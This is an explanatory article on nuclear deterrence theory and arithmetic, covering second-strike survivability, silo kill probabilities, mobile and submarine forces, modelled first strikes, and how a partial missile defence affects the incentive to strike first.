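# Nuclear deterrence under partial defences and fear of a rival's technological breakthrough

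## Mutual vulnerability and what makes it stable

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, it has rested largely on mutual vulnerability, a condition in which each side can devastate the other even after absorbing a first attack. This condition depends on enough weapons surviving the attack to answer it, and on no defence being able to stop all of them. A missile defence may come to stop some of the warheads, or one side may find a way to destroy the other's weapons before they are launched. Much of the theory of deterrence concerns what governments do when they expect such a change or fear that a rival will achieve it first. Artificial intelligence is the latest possible source of such a change, because it might help a state find hidden missiles and submarines.

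### The basic terms

Deterrence by punishment threatens an attacker with harm greater than any gain, while deterrence by denial persuades him that the attack would fail, for instance because a defence would stop it. Nuclear rivals have relied mostly on punishment because nobody has known how to stop a large nuclear attack.

A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, and a second strike is the retaliation. The second-strike force consists of the weapons that would survive a first strike and the command system that would fire them. A counterforce attack targets an enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities. A country attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger, perhaps years later. Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads land. This saves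 the missiles from destruction but leaves only a few minutes to find out whether the sensors are right.

Strategists use "stability" in two senses. Crisis stability means that neither side gains enough from striking first in a crisis to be tempted to do so. Arms-race stability means that neither side feels pressed to build more or newer weapons in response to the other. A measure can help one and harm the other, as the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) showed with a calculation in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one missile on the ground. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker needs just over 200 to cut the survivors below 100. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if the defender has 800, the attacker needs more than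 2,400.

A build-up from 200 to 800 missiles on each side makes a disarming strike much harder, but it is also the kind of race that arms-race stability rules out. A treaty that cut both sides back to 200 would end the race but leave each exposed to a rival who had hidden a modest reserve. Schelling thought the example too simplified to make a strong case for arms races. It also assumes that each missile carries a single warhead. A missile with several warheads can threaten several enemy missiles, so larger equal arsenals no longer bring the same safety.

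### From having weapons to having weapons that survive

The idea that retaliation could prevent war took shape within months of Hiroshima. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) argued that the bomb favoured aggressors only if they need not fear retaliation. He was answering many of the scientists who had built it, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who thought it a weapon for aggressors. An aggressor who must fear retaliation gains little by destroying the enemy's cities some hours before he loses his own. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, as would the attacker's mere belief in a good chance. The American military establishment had until then existed to win wars, but he wrote that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." He added that having more bombs than the other power would make relatively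 little difference, since the better-armed side would still suffer incalculable destruction.

Brodie knew that retaliation would need preparation, so he wanted the retaliatory force in widely dispersed reservations, underground where possible, with its own communications. Its commander would have the authority to retaliate as soon as he had established with certainty that atomic bombs were hitting the country, because by then the supreme command might be dead or out of reach. Letting a commander fire without orders also creates a risk that he will fire by mistake.

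A critic writing for the Hoover Institution objects that Brodie based a permanent doctrine on the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, two flimsy, unprepared cities, and that a 20-kiloton bomb may do little to a hardened target. The objection lost most of its force for cities within a decade, when hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful arrived. It is sound for weapons in bunkers, but there it supports Brodie's programme, because hardening can also protect the force that retaliates.

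By the late 1950s most Western commentators believed that neither side would dare to attack because both had nuclear weapons. Albert Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), printed in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959, challenged this view. Its central distinction was between a capability to strike first and a capability to strike second. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would almost certainly never arrive. Even with the bombers at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything short of a bomb crater, he put the chance that one would survive at about one in a million. A thousand warheads per bomber produce odds of that order even if each warhead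 has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of a direct hit.

Surviving was in any case only one of six hurdles. A retaliatory force had to

- operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost, without accidents or false alarms;
- survive the enemy's attack;
- receive a decision to retaliate, which someone has to make and transmit;
- reach enemy territory with enough fuel;
- get through fighters and missile defences;
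- destroy the target despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A weapon must clear every hurdle to destroy its target, so the losses multiply. With an 80 per cent chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, it has about one chance in three of succeeding. Wohlstetter also saw that a system which did well at one hurdle often did badly at the next. The Polaris submarine, then in development, was the hardest target for an enemy to find, but orders might not reach it, and its small missiles had little room for decoys. Spending heavily on survival would also leave money for only a small force, and enemy defences are disproportionately effective against a small force.

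Wohlstetter also insisted that deterrence depends on comparative risk. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and its leaders might one day expect smaller losses from a well-planned surprise attack. If they also faced a disastrous defeat in a peripheral war, revolt among their satellites or an American strike, attacking could seem safer to them than holding back.

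He warned that the United States might lack the power to deter at critical junctures in the 1960s, but no attack came. He admitted that estimates of future weapons were "wildly uncertain", and his case relied on rapid growth in Soviet striking power. But the distinction between owning weapons and owning weapons that would survive an attack does not depend on his forecast, and nearly every later argument about deterrence uses it.

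### How fear alone can cause an attack

Vulnerable forces can also push two governments into a war that neither wants. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could happen to rational players. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

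The simplest version of the model, which Schelling worked out in the book, gives peace a value of 1 to each side and a war in which both attack at once a value of 0. A side that achieves surprise gets $h$, which is less than 1, and its victim gets $-h$. Let $P$ be the chance that the opponent attacks when he "should not", through irrationality, a misjudged interest or an accident. Then

- attacking is worth $(1-P)h$, because surprise works only if the opponent is not attacking as well;
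- waiting is worth $(1-P) - Ph$.

Waiting is the better choice as long as $P < 1 - h$. If a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace ($h = 0.5$), a government can tolerate up to a 50 per cent chance that its rival will attack without good reason. If it is worth nine-tenths as much ($h = 0.9$), the limit is 10 per cent. Vulnerable weapons raise $h$ because a first strike against them would accomplish more, so less suspicion is enough to trigger one.

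The model does not generate the spiral of "he thinks we think he'll attack" that Schelling set out to study. When both players know $P$ and $h$, both attack if the danger exceeds the limit for either of them. Otherwise, fear of the other's fear adds nothing. The spiral returns once Schelling gives each side an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and for a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will act on thinner evidence. That raises the chance that it launches on a false alarm, which gives its rival reason to act on thinner evidence too. Each step is rational, and whether the process settles down or keeps escalating depends on the parameter values.

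Counterintuitively, a state can gain by paying for a better warning system for its rival, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. In Schelling's comparison, two distrustful partners each keep a padlock on their shared vault, and if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

The model leaves out a great deal, above all that governments have to guess at $P$ and $h$ and may guess differently. Schelling's general conclusion, which requires fewer assumptions, is that a balance is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back by striking first. A missile able to hit only cities is therefore, in his terms, "profoundly defensive", because its owner gains nothing by firing it first, whereas an accurate missile aimed at other missiles is a constant temptation to strike first. He suggested that Americans should perhaps not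 even want to be the only ones with an invulnerable missile submarine.

### McNamara's numbers

Robert McNamara, US secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, eventually turned these ideas into a standard for buying weapons. In his earlier "No Cities" speech at Ann Arbor, McNamara (1962) proposed that if Moscow attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the United States should aim at Soviet military forces and spare civilians. The speech caused a furor, partly because the public feared that a limited nuclear war would be more likely to happen, and he soon played the idea down in favour of "assured destruction".

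The new standard, as defined in *Comments on Department of Defense Draft Memorandum* (1963), was that the American force should be able, under pessimistic assumptions, to destroy enough Soviet industry and kill enough of the Soviet population that a deliberate first strike could not be a rational policy. McNamara (1964), in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, a top-secret memorandum to President Johnson, quantified "enough" as about a quarter of the Soviet population, some 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industrial capacity. He granted that nobody could say precisely how much destruction deterrence required.

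The missiles had to meet this standard after a Soviet attack. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech of September 1967, McNamara described the worst plausible case, in which the United States absorbs the full weight of an attack on its forces, command system, industry and cities, and can still damage the aggressor so badly that his society is no longer viable. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the period, McNamara's annual statements to Congress used estimates that his analysts had probably prepared, and people debated them publicly at the time.

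The criterion rests on a judgement about what Soviet leaders would find unbearable, and no observation could have confirmed that judgement. It was useful in practice because it set a point at which the United States could stop adding weapons. The 1963 comments already used it this way, to argue that fewer Minuteman missiles than the Defense Department proposed would be enough. The same reasoning made McNamara wary of missile defence. In *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), the version of the 1967 speech that the U.S. Department of Defense released, he predicted that a heavy American defence would lead the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it.

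### Did mutual vulnerability ever govern policy?

Scholars disagree about how far governments acted on the logic of mutual vulnerability. Robert Jervis, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), and Kenneth Waltz, in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990), argued that secure retaliation makes superiority pointless. In their view, a state that cannot prevent a rival from destroying its cities gains nothing useful from a lead of a thousand warheads, so rivals with survivable forces should behave cautiously and can safely stop comparing warhead numbers. Both relied more on this reasoning, and on the public record of superpower crises that stopped short of war, than on archives.

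In declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive (2021), Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who advised the government on arms control, described mutual deterrence in 1967 as an unpleasant code to live by, but one that had worked. The same year, McNamara called the arms race an insane road that both countries were following. At the Glassboro summit that June, he explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why missile defences were destabilising. Kosygin was bemused, so it is unsafe to assume that the two governments shared a theory of deterrence.

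Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), reply that secure retaliation is hard to achieve and harder to be sure of, and that both superpowers kept looking for a counterforce advantage. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), by Austin Long and Green, used declassified records and interviews to reconstruct American efforts to track Soviet submarines and mobile missiles.

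American papers of the 1960s give this side a good deal of support:

- A Joint Staff review of June 1964, which the National Security Archive (2018) obtained, covers guidance for the actual war plan. That guidance demanded 95 per cent damage to top-priority targets, and it also aimed to end the Soviet Union's existence as a major industrial power.
- A Joint Staff synopsis, *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, has McNamara asking for forces that could limit damage to the United States as well as destroy the attacker, though he worried that the Soviet response made damage limitation very uncertain.
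- For the 1968 budget, McNamara, in a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, recommended multiple-warhead missiles for 31 Poseidon submarines and for 400 of the 1,000 land-based Minutemen.

The National Security Archive sums up its own collection by noting that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought strategic advantage.

The war plan is strong evidence that "assured destruction" was a measure for setting budgets, not a description of how the bombers and missiles would have been used. The multiple warheads are weaker evidence, because putting several warheads on one missile can help overwhelm a defence as well as target more silos, and the purchase alone is not enough to establish which purpose mattered.

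More important, much of the archival evidence does not contradict Jervis. He knew that American planners sought advantage, and he thought they were mistaken. Proof that they sought it does not refute his argument unless they could also have achieved it. The documents do refute a simpler belief, common in popular accounts, that both governments accepted their vulnerability and planned accordingly. Whether a first strike could ever have worked is a separate question that depends on how many weapons would have survived it.

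### The forces of 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) publishes the most widely used estimates of their arsenals. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile includes deployed warheads and usable ones in storage, and the total inventory also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

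| Country | Deployed | Stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

*SIPRI estimates for January 2026; all figures are approximate, and a dash means nil or negligible.*

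Russia and the United States hold about 83 per cent of the world's usable warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). No treaty has capped their strategic forces since New START expired in February 2026. China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. It has loaded hundreds of missiles into new silo fields and could have as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by about 2030, though even 1,000 warheads would be only a quarter of either country's present stockpile. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all Russian or American, are on ballistic missiles at high alert.

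The table counts what states own, not what would survive an attack, so Wohlstetter's complaint about Rovere's ten bombers applies to it too. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked airbases deep inside Russia with more than 100 conventionally armed drones that its agents had smuggled into the country over several months. SIPRI says the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Russia still had its missiles and submarines, but it had to disperse its remaining bombers.

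## How many weapons survive a first strike

The number of weapons that survive a first strike depends mostly on how their owner bases them. Survival is easiest to estimate for missiles in silos, because the attacker knows where every silo is and only has to hit it. Mobile launchers, bombers and submarines survive by being somewhere the attacker does not expect, so their survival is much harder to estimate.

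### The arithmetic for silos

A silo is a concrete shaft that protects its missile against everything except a very close explosion. Engineers rate a silo's hardness by the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi). A warhead's lethal radius is the greatest distance at which its explosion would destroy the silo. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land.

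Suppose that warheads scatter around the silo in a bell curve that is equally wide in every direction. The chance of missing by more than a distance $r$ is then $0.5^{(r/\text{CEP})^2}$, which is one-half at the CEP, as the definition requires, and one-sixteenth at twice the CEP. A warhead that arrives and explodes destroys the silo unless it misses by more than the lethal radius, so its single-shot kill probability is

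$$P_k = 1 - 0.5^{(\text{lethal radius}/\text{CEP})^2}$$

Alan Washburn gives this formula in *Notes on Firing Theory*. He remarks that analysts have applied it in cases where it is at best approximate, such as weapons that scatter much more along their line of flight than across it.

If an attacker's warheads have a lethal radius of twice their CEP, the formula gives a kill probability of 0.94. If 85 per cent of the attacker's missiles work, one warhead has a probability of about 0.80 of destroying a silo, and two have a probability of about 0.96. An attack on 300 silos with 600 warheads, two at each silo, therefore leaves about 12 silos intact. If warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that no silo survives is about 3 in a million. The table repeats the calculation for a less accurate and a more accurate warhead.

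| Lethal radius ÷ CEP | Kill probability, one warhead | Kill probability, two warheads | Expected survivors out of 300 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 99 | negligible |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 12 | 3 in a million |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 7 | 1 in 900 |

*Missile reliability is 0.85 throughout, and all failures are independent.*

The first doubling of accuracy helps the attacker far more than the second. Once warheads almost never miss, the silos that survive are those where both missiles broke down. Better guidance can't prevent that, so the attacker has to send more warheads. With the most accurate warheads in the table, sending a third to each silo lowers the expected number of surviving silos to one and raises the chance of destroying them all to 36 per cent. A fourth raises that chance to 86 per cent, but the attack then takes 1,200 warheads, about two-thirds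 of those the United States has deployed.

Accuracy also matters more than explosive power. At the pressures that crush a silo, the lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Hardening a silo shrinks the lethal radius. Leitenberg (2026), in a study dating from 1985, observed that a moderately accurate American missile might do well against a Soviet silo built for 300 psi, but would probably lose that capability if the Soviets hardened the silo to 2,000 psi. By the cube-root rule, this hardening nearly halves the lethal radius. A warhead with a 50 per cent chance of destroying the softer silo would have about an 18 per cent chance against the harder one.

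### When warheads fail together

In the early 1980s many American officials believed the Soviet Union could destroy most of their land-based missiles in a first strike. In *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, Bunn and Tsipis (1983) examined the calculation behind this "window of vulnerability". The best Soviet warheads had a yield of about 550 kilotons and an estimated CEP of 250 metres, and the United States had 1,000 Minuteman silos that could withstand about 2,000 psi. One warhead that worked perfectly had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a silo, and two had an 86 per cent chance. With a more plausible reliability of 75 per cent, the figure for two warheads fell to 72 per cent, close to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's estimate at the time.

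Bunn and Tsipis then asked what would happen if things went somewhat worse than the attacker expected. Starting from 72 per cent, the share of silos destroyed would fall to

- 66 per cent if the CEP were 10 per cent larger;
- 67 per cent if reliability were 10 per cent lower;
- 66 per cent if the effective yield were 25 per cent lower;
- 68 per cent if the silos were 20 per cent harder;
- 65 per cent if the first warheads interfered with the second.

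If all of these happened at once, only 45 per cent of the silos would be destroyed.

An attacker cannot count on such errors averaging out, because many of them affect the whole force. If a map places a silo 20 metres too far south, it probably misplaces the rest of the missile field too. Missiles launched from neighbouring silos share the same errors in their model of the earth's gravity. Random errors would largely average out over 2,000 warheads, but a completely shared error would affect all of them in the same way. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, whereas a wartime flight could cover nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even American estimates of how well American silos would withstand one came from theory and from tests on scale models with chemical explosives.

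An explosion close to the ground throws up debris that can destroy another attacking warhead falling through it at six kilometres a second, an effect strategists call fratricide. The larger particles take up to 20 minutes to settle. If the attacker waits that long, the defender may launch missiles that survived the first wave before the second arrives. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that fratricide and these launches together would cut the share destroyed from 72 to 56 per cent, though the attacker might prevent the launches by setting off further warheads over the missile field at regular intervals.

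If, in the 300-silo example, there is a 5 per cent chance that a common fault halves every warhead's chance of success, the expected number of surviving silos rises only from 12 to 17. But if the fault exists, about 109 survive. Correlation can also help the attacker. In the extreme case where all warheads succeed or fail together, the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of destroying every silo and a 20 per cent chance of destroying none. The figure of 3 in a million is therefore a poor measure of the defender's safety. *Probability Distributions for Weapon System Effectiveness*, a report from an American weapons laboratory, treats both accuracy and lethal radius as uncertain, and so gives a spread of answers instead of a single one.

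The formula has no term for bad intelligence, which is another shared error. If an attacker overlooks ten silos, at least those ten will survive, however accurate his weapons are. The National Academies' *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons* (2005) lists precise knowledge of a target's type and configuration among the more important uncertainties in attacking hard and deeply buried targets.

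Bunn and Tsipis analysed the Soviet missiles of 1983, and better guidance was bound to weaken their case. Later in the decade, *ICBM vulnerability* reviewed the same calculations and concluded that American silos might still be survivable but would certainly be vulnerable by the mid-1990s. The number of warheads in each silo also matters. A third Soviet wave against the Minuteman force would have used 1,000 warheads to destroy about 250 American ones. But if the United States had put 100 ten-warhead MX missiles into those silos, as the Reagan administration proposed, 200 Soviet warheads could have destroyed 770 American ones, even under conditions unfavourable to the attacker.

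### Mobile launchers, bombers and submarines

A missile launcher on a truck is much easier to wreck than a silo, so its safety depends on the attacker not knowing where it is. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Cyber Weapons and Precision-Guided Munitions* (2017), coalition aircraft flew about 215 sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers without a confirmed kill. A nuclear attacker who cannot find the launchers can instead bombard the whole area where they might be, which strategists call a barrage attack.

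The number of warheads needed to destroy mobile launchers depends on the area in which they could be hiding. If a pressure of 5 psi is enough to disable a launcher, a 550-kiloton explosion can do so from about five kilometres away. One warhead therefore covers nearly 80 square kilometres, compared with about 0.3 against a silo built to withstand 2,000 psi. A launcher that leaves its garrison at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, which is about the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Covering that circle takes 16 warheads. It takes 64 after one hour and 256 after two, because the area grows with the square of the time. If the owner has ten such garrisons whose circles do not overlap, a barrage after two hours would need 2,560 warheads, more than any country now has deployed.

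These figures are rough. The attacker needs more warheads because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps and some warheads will fail, but needs fewer if the launchers have to stay on a few roads. If $n$ warheads, each covering an area $a$, fall at random over a total area $A$, a launcher survives with a probability of about $e^{-na/A}$, which is 37 per cent for 64 warheads after one hour. A barrage could thus destroy a large share of a mobile force, but it would rarely destroy all of it unless the launchers were still close to home.

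Bombers on the ground are soft targets at known airfields, as Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 showed, and they survive only if they take off in time or disperse beforehand. A submarine in port is equally exposed, and one warhead can destroy it with all its missiles. A submarine at sea is safe as long as nobody can find it. But an attacker who learned to track one might be able to track most of the others, so the submarine force could become vulnerable all at once, whereas silos become vulnerable gradually as missiles improve.

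Each basing method has its own weakness, so an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems at once. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists destroying silos, mobile launchers and submarines among the tasks an attacker must accomplish simultaneously, along with preventing the victim from launching on warning. If the chances of success are independent, even a 90 per cent chance of complete success against each of four kinds of target gives only a 66 per cent chance against all four. They might not be independent, mainly because a surprise attack that catches the submarines in port will probably also catch the bombers on their runways and the mobile launchers in their garages.

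### A modelled American strike on Russia

By the early 2000s Russia's forces had shrunk and its submarines rarely went on patrol. Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, modelled a surprise American attack on this force and concluded that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably destroy the long-range nuclear arsenals of Russia and China in a first strike. Their modelled attack used 2,890 warheads on 799 Russian targets, between three and four per target. They assumed that Russia was at its peacetime level of alert, with submarines in port, bombers on a few airfields and mobile missiles in garrison, and that it could not fire its missiles before the first warheads landed. They wrote that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably still fail.

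Several political scientists disputed the implications of this in Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters to which Lieber and Press replied. James Wirtz objected that the model's assumptions had determined its result. If Russia had been given the same advantages, he wrote, the model would have shown Russian primacy. He also doubted that the United States would ever have both the opportunity and a motive to attack at the same time. Russia's forces might be exposed in quiet times, when no American president would have a reason to attack. In a crisis a president might have a reason, but Russia could then send a few submarines to sea and move some mobile missiles out of their garrisons.

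Lieber and Press answered that none of the critics had challenged their finding that the strike could work. They had tested different values for the accuracy and reliability of American weapons. The attack would still have left the United States with more than 350 deployed warheads, with over 1,000 operational within days. They also thought going on alert might not protect Russia in future, because its submarine crews were losing their skills and the United States was getting better at finding mobile launchers. Going on alert could not protect China until it had enough mobile missiles that could reach the American mainland.

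A first strike might destroy a force left in its peacetime positions. But testing how the result changes with the accuracy and reliability of the attacking weapons does not address Wirtz's objection, which concerns surprise. A few submarines at sea would change the result more than any plausible variation in accuracy.

Lieber and Press also expected the balance to shift further in America's favour, but this has mostly not happened. Russia moved a larger share of its warheads to mobile missiles and built quieter submarines, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). China had between 80 and 130 nuclear weapons in 2006, only about 30 of them usable at intercontinental range, and now has about 620 warheads. Lieber and Press had warned that American improvements might push both countries into such a build-up, but the build-up alone does not prove that those improvements caused it.

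### What better accuracy has changed

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) calculated that an American land-based missile had about a 54 per cent chance of destroying a silo hardened to 3,000 psi in 1985, and more than a 74 per cent chance in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent with the larger of the two types of warhead they carry. Bunn and Tsipis had left submarine-launched missiles out of their modelled attack on silos in 1983 because they were too inaccurate, but by 2017 these missiles were among the best weapons for such an attack.

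Lieber and Press also argued that accuracy largely solves the problem of fratricide. A reviewer for ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, summarises their reasoning as follows: modern warheads will sometimes fail, but they will not miss. If the first warhead works, it destroys the silo, so the second need not survive the debris. If the first breaks down in flight, it causes no explosion over the silo that could interfere with the second. The attacker can therefore send warheads close together, which also leaves surviving missiles no time to escape between waves. This is a good answer to the fratricide that Bunn and Tsipis described, as long as the second warhead arrives before debris drifts across from neighbouring silos. The argument does not address faults shared by the whole force or weapons that the attacker cannot find.

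Cutting arsenals makes accurate weapons more dangerous because it leaves fewer targets, as Lieber and Press (2017) stressed. In the 300-silo example, 600 warheads have practically no chance of destroying every silo. If the defender had only 100 silos, the attacker could send six warheads to each and, on the same assumptions, would have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all. Fratricide would make six warheads per silo much less effective, but Schelling's missile calculation supports the same conclusion about cuts. Lieber and Press concluded that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. Better counterforce weapons, however, would also give Russia and China more reason to enlarge their arsenals.

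More accurate missiles also let the attacker use smaller warheads, which kill fewer people. Pimpale, drawing on Lieber and Press, suggests that very accurate, low-yield weapons could reduce the deaths from a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral restraint on launching one. Snyder's *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos* (2024) extends the calculation to conventional weapons. It compares the ground shock from conventional explosives buried near a silo with that from a nuclear explosion at the surface to find how close the conventional weapon would have to land. This distance replaces the lethal radius in the kill-probability formula.

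### How much retaliation is enough to deter

Even a very successful first strike may leave the defender some weapons, so deterrence depends heavily on how many the attacker is willing to absorb. Tom Sauer, another of the 2007 critics, held that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough to deter, because he could hardly imagine an American interest worth losing a major city. Wirtz argued that even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders. He cited an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed at American cities to maximize casualties, would promptly kill between 25 and 66 million people.

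Lieber and Press thought this too optimistic. Governments took enormous risks in both world wars, and most of those that did lost far more than one city. In the 1950s, American strategy called for a huge nuclear attack on the entire communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although American leaders could not be sure of escaping retaliation. According to Lieber and Press, those leaders changed their plans only after concluding that enough Soviet weapons would survive to destroy several American cities.

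The 1950s example is more telling, because the leaders of 1914 did not know how much harm their war would do, and most of that harm came over years rather than hours. But no president ever had to carry out the 1950s plan, so it shows what a government was prepared to threaten, not necessarily what it would have done. The plan was also for a war that American leaders believed was about to start anyway. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* adds that a state's will to retaliate matters as well as the number of weapons it has, and that a state finds it especially hard to show it would retaliate on behalf of an ally. A few surviving weapons might therefore deter an attack on a country's own cities but not on its allies.

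The same calculation can also look different to a planner and to a political leader. In the 300-silo example, a planner could report that the attack would destroy 96 per cent of the enemy's silos. The leader would have to ask what the other 12 missiles might do, and whether the estimate could be wrong. Bunn and Tsipis similarly distinguished the expected outcome from "the worst plausible outcome", which they thought would weigh more heavily with anyone considering an attack. The defender's planners also assume the worst, which for them is an attack that works almost perfectly. Each side can therefore feel vulnerable and go on buying weapons, even though neither would dare to strike.

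This caution is weaker when a leader expects war anyway, because he then weighs the risk of striking first against the risk of waiting, as Wohlstetter described. Suppose that 12 surviving missiles would do a tenth of the damage of a full enemy attack. A leader who cared only about limiting damage to his own country would do better to strike first if he thought the chance of an enemy attack was above 10 per cent. In peacetime, he might consider the same 12 missiles an overwhelming reason not to attack.

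## How a partial missile defence changes the incentive to strike first

A partial defence stops some warheads but could not protect a country against a full attack. It matters most against retaliation, because the victim of a first strike has few warheads left to send. Critics have argued since the 1960s that such a defence makes striking first more attractive. Supporters reply that it makes an attacker less sure of success. Both effects exist, and which is larger depends mainly on what the defence protects and how many weapons would survive the first strike.

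### The arithmetic of leakage

Leakage is the number or share of attacking warheads that get through a defence. To estimate it, Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, treated each interception as a gamble with a fixed chance of success. Let $k$ be the chance that one interceptor destroys its target, and $n$ the number of interceptors that the defence fires at each warhead. Let $P_{\text{track}}$ be the chance that the defence detects a warhead, follows it and recognises it as a warhead. The chance of destroying that warhead is then

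$$K = P_{\text{track}}\,[1-(1-k)^n]$$

If $W$ warheads arrive, an average of $W(1-K)$ get through, and the chance that none gets through is $K^W$. Firing more interceptors brings the bracket closer to 1 but cannot raise $K$ above $P_{\text{track}}$, because a warhead that the defence mistakes for a decoy gets through however many interceptors are left. Wilkening considered four shots at each target a reasonable upper limit, since a defence can handle only a limited number of interceptors in flight at once.

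Suppose a country has 200 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success, and perfect tracking. If its enemy launches a full attack of 1,500 warheads, the country can fire at only 200 of them, so it destroys about 140 and about 1,360 get through. Now suppose the country strikes first and leaves its enemy only 50 warheads. It can fire four interceptors at each one, so each warhead has a $0.3^4$, or 0.8 per cent, chance of getting through. On average, 0.4 warheads get through, and the chance that none does is about two in three.

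| Warheads arriving | Interceptors per warhead | Expected leakage | Share getting through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | fewer than 1 | 1,360 | 91% | negligible |
| 400 | fewer than 1 | 260 | 65% | negligible |
| 200 | 1 | 60 | 30% | negligible |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 9% | negligible |
| 50 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8% | 67% |

*200 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of success; perfect tracking and independent failures.*

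The defence destroys nearly three times as many warheads in the full attack as in the weakened one, but 1,360 of the full attack's 1,500 warheads would still get through and destroy the country. Against the weakened attack, the defence reduces 50 nuclear explosions to a one-in-three chance of suffering any. A leader who would never accept 50 explosions might accept that risk.

The calculation assumes an optimistic success rate for the defence. Wilkening reported that designers in the 1990s hoped for a single-shot success rate of 0.80 to 0.85, but the Patriot interceptor apparently achieved only 0.09 to 0.25 in the 1991 Gulf War, and possibly less, partly because badly built Iraqi missiles broke up and swerved by accident. At a rate of 0.25, about 16 of the 50 warheads would get through if the defender fired four shots at each.

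Decoys are a cheaper way to beat the defence than extra warheads. If each of the 50 warheads travels with three decoys that look identical to the defence's sensors, the defence faces 200 targets and can fire once at each, so about 15 warheads get through. It could save interceptors by firing once, checking the result and firing again only at the remaining targets. But Wilkening estimated that defending the continental United States this way would require between four and nine sites instead of one, as well as a reliable way of telling whether the first shot had worked.

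A failure that affects every shot is more serious. If there is a 20 per cent chance that decoys defeat the whole system, expected leakage in the 50-warhead case rises from 0.4 to about 10. This average is misleading because in most cases either nothing gets through, which has a 53 per cent chance, or everything does. Wilkening's formula applies the tracking failure to each warhead separately. At a 20 per cent failure rate, expected leakage is also about 10, but the chance that nothing gets through falls to about one in 100,000. A reckless leader would much prefer the risk of whole-system failure, because it leaves a better-than-even chance of escaping unharmed.

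### Why a small defence can stop a large retaliation

A defence can also stop more retaliating warheads than its stated goal suggests. Fetter (1994), in *Strategic Defenses*, studied plans for an American system to stop limited attacks, such as a rogue commander launching every missile on one Russian submarine. Such an attack could involve up to 100 warheads, and he assumed that the defence must let through no more than one in 100. He estimated that this would take at least 1,000 interceptors in orbit and 500 on the ground, and that a system of that size could intercept thousands of warheads in other circumstances.

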